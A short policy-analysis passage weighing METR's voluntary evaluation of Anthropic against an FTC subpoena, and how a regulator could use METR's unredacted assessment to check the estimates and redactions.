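Anthropic could decline METR's requests and drop a planned check. An FTC subpoena would remedy that weakness, because the agency would choose what to ask for and the company would need legal grounds to refuse. But a company under legal orders tends to answer through its lawyers, who have reason to disclose no more than they must, whereas Anthropic's researchers talked to METR about what the numbers meant and where they were unsure. An agency might therefore receive more documents than METR did and understand them less well.

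METR's assessment could help with that. An official with the unredacted version would have the evidence METR found most informative and METR's explanation of how to interpret it. She could check whether the evidence supported the estimates of a factor of two and 80 percent, and whether Anthropic's reason for each redaction was good. Her report might have to leave out the same trade secrets, but Anthropic would not decide what counted as a secret.
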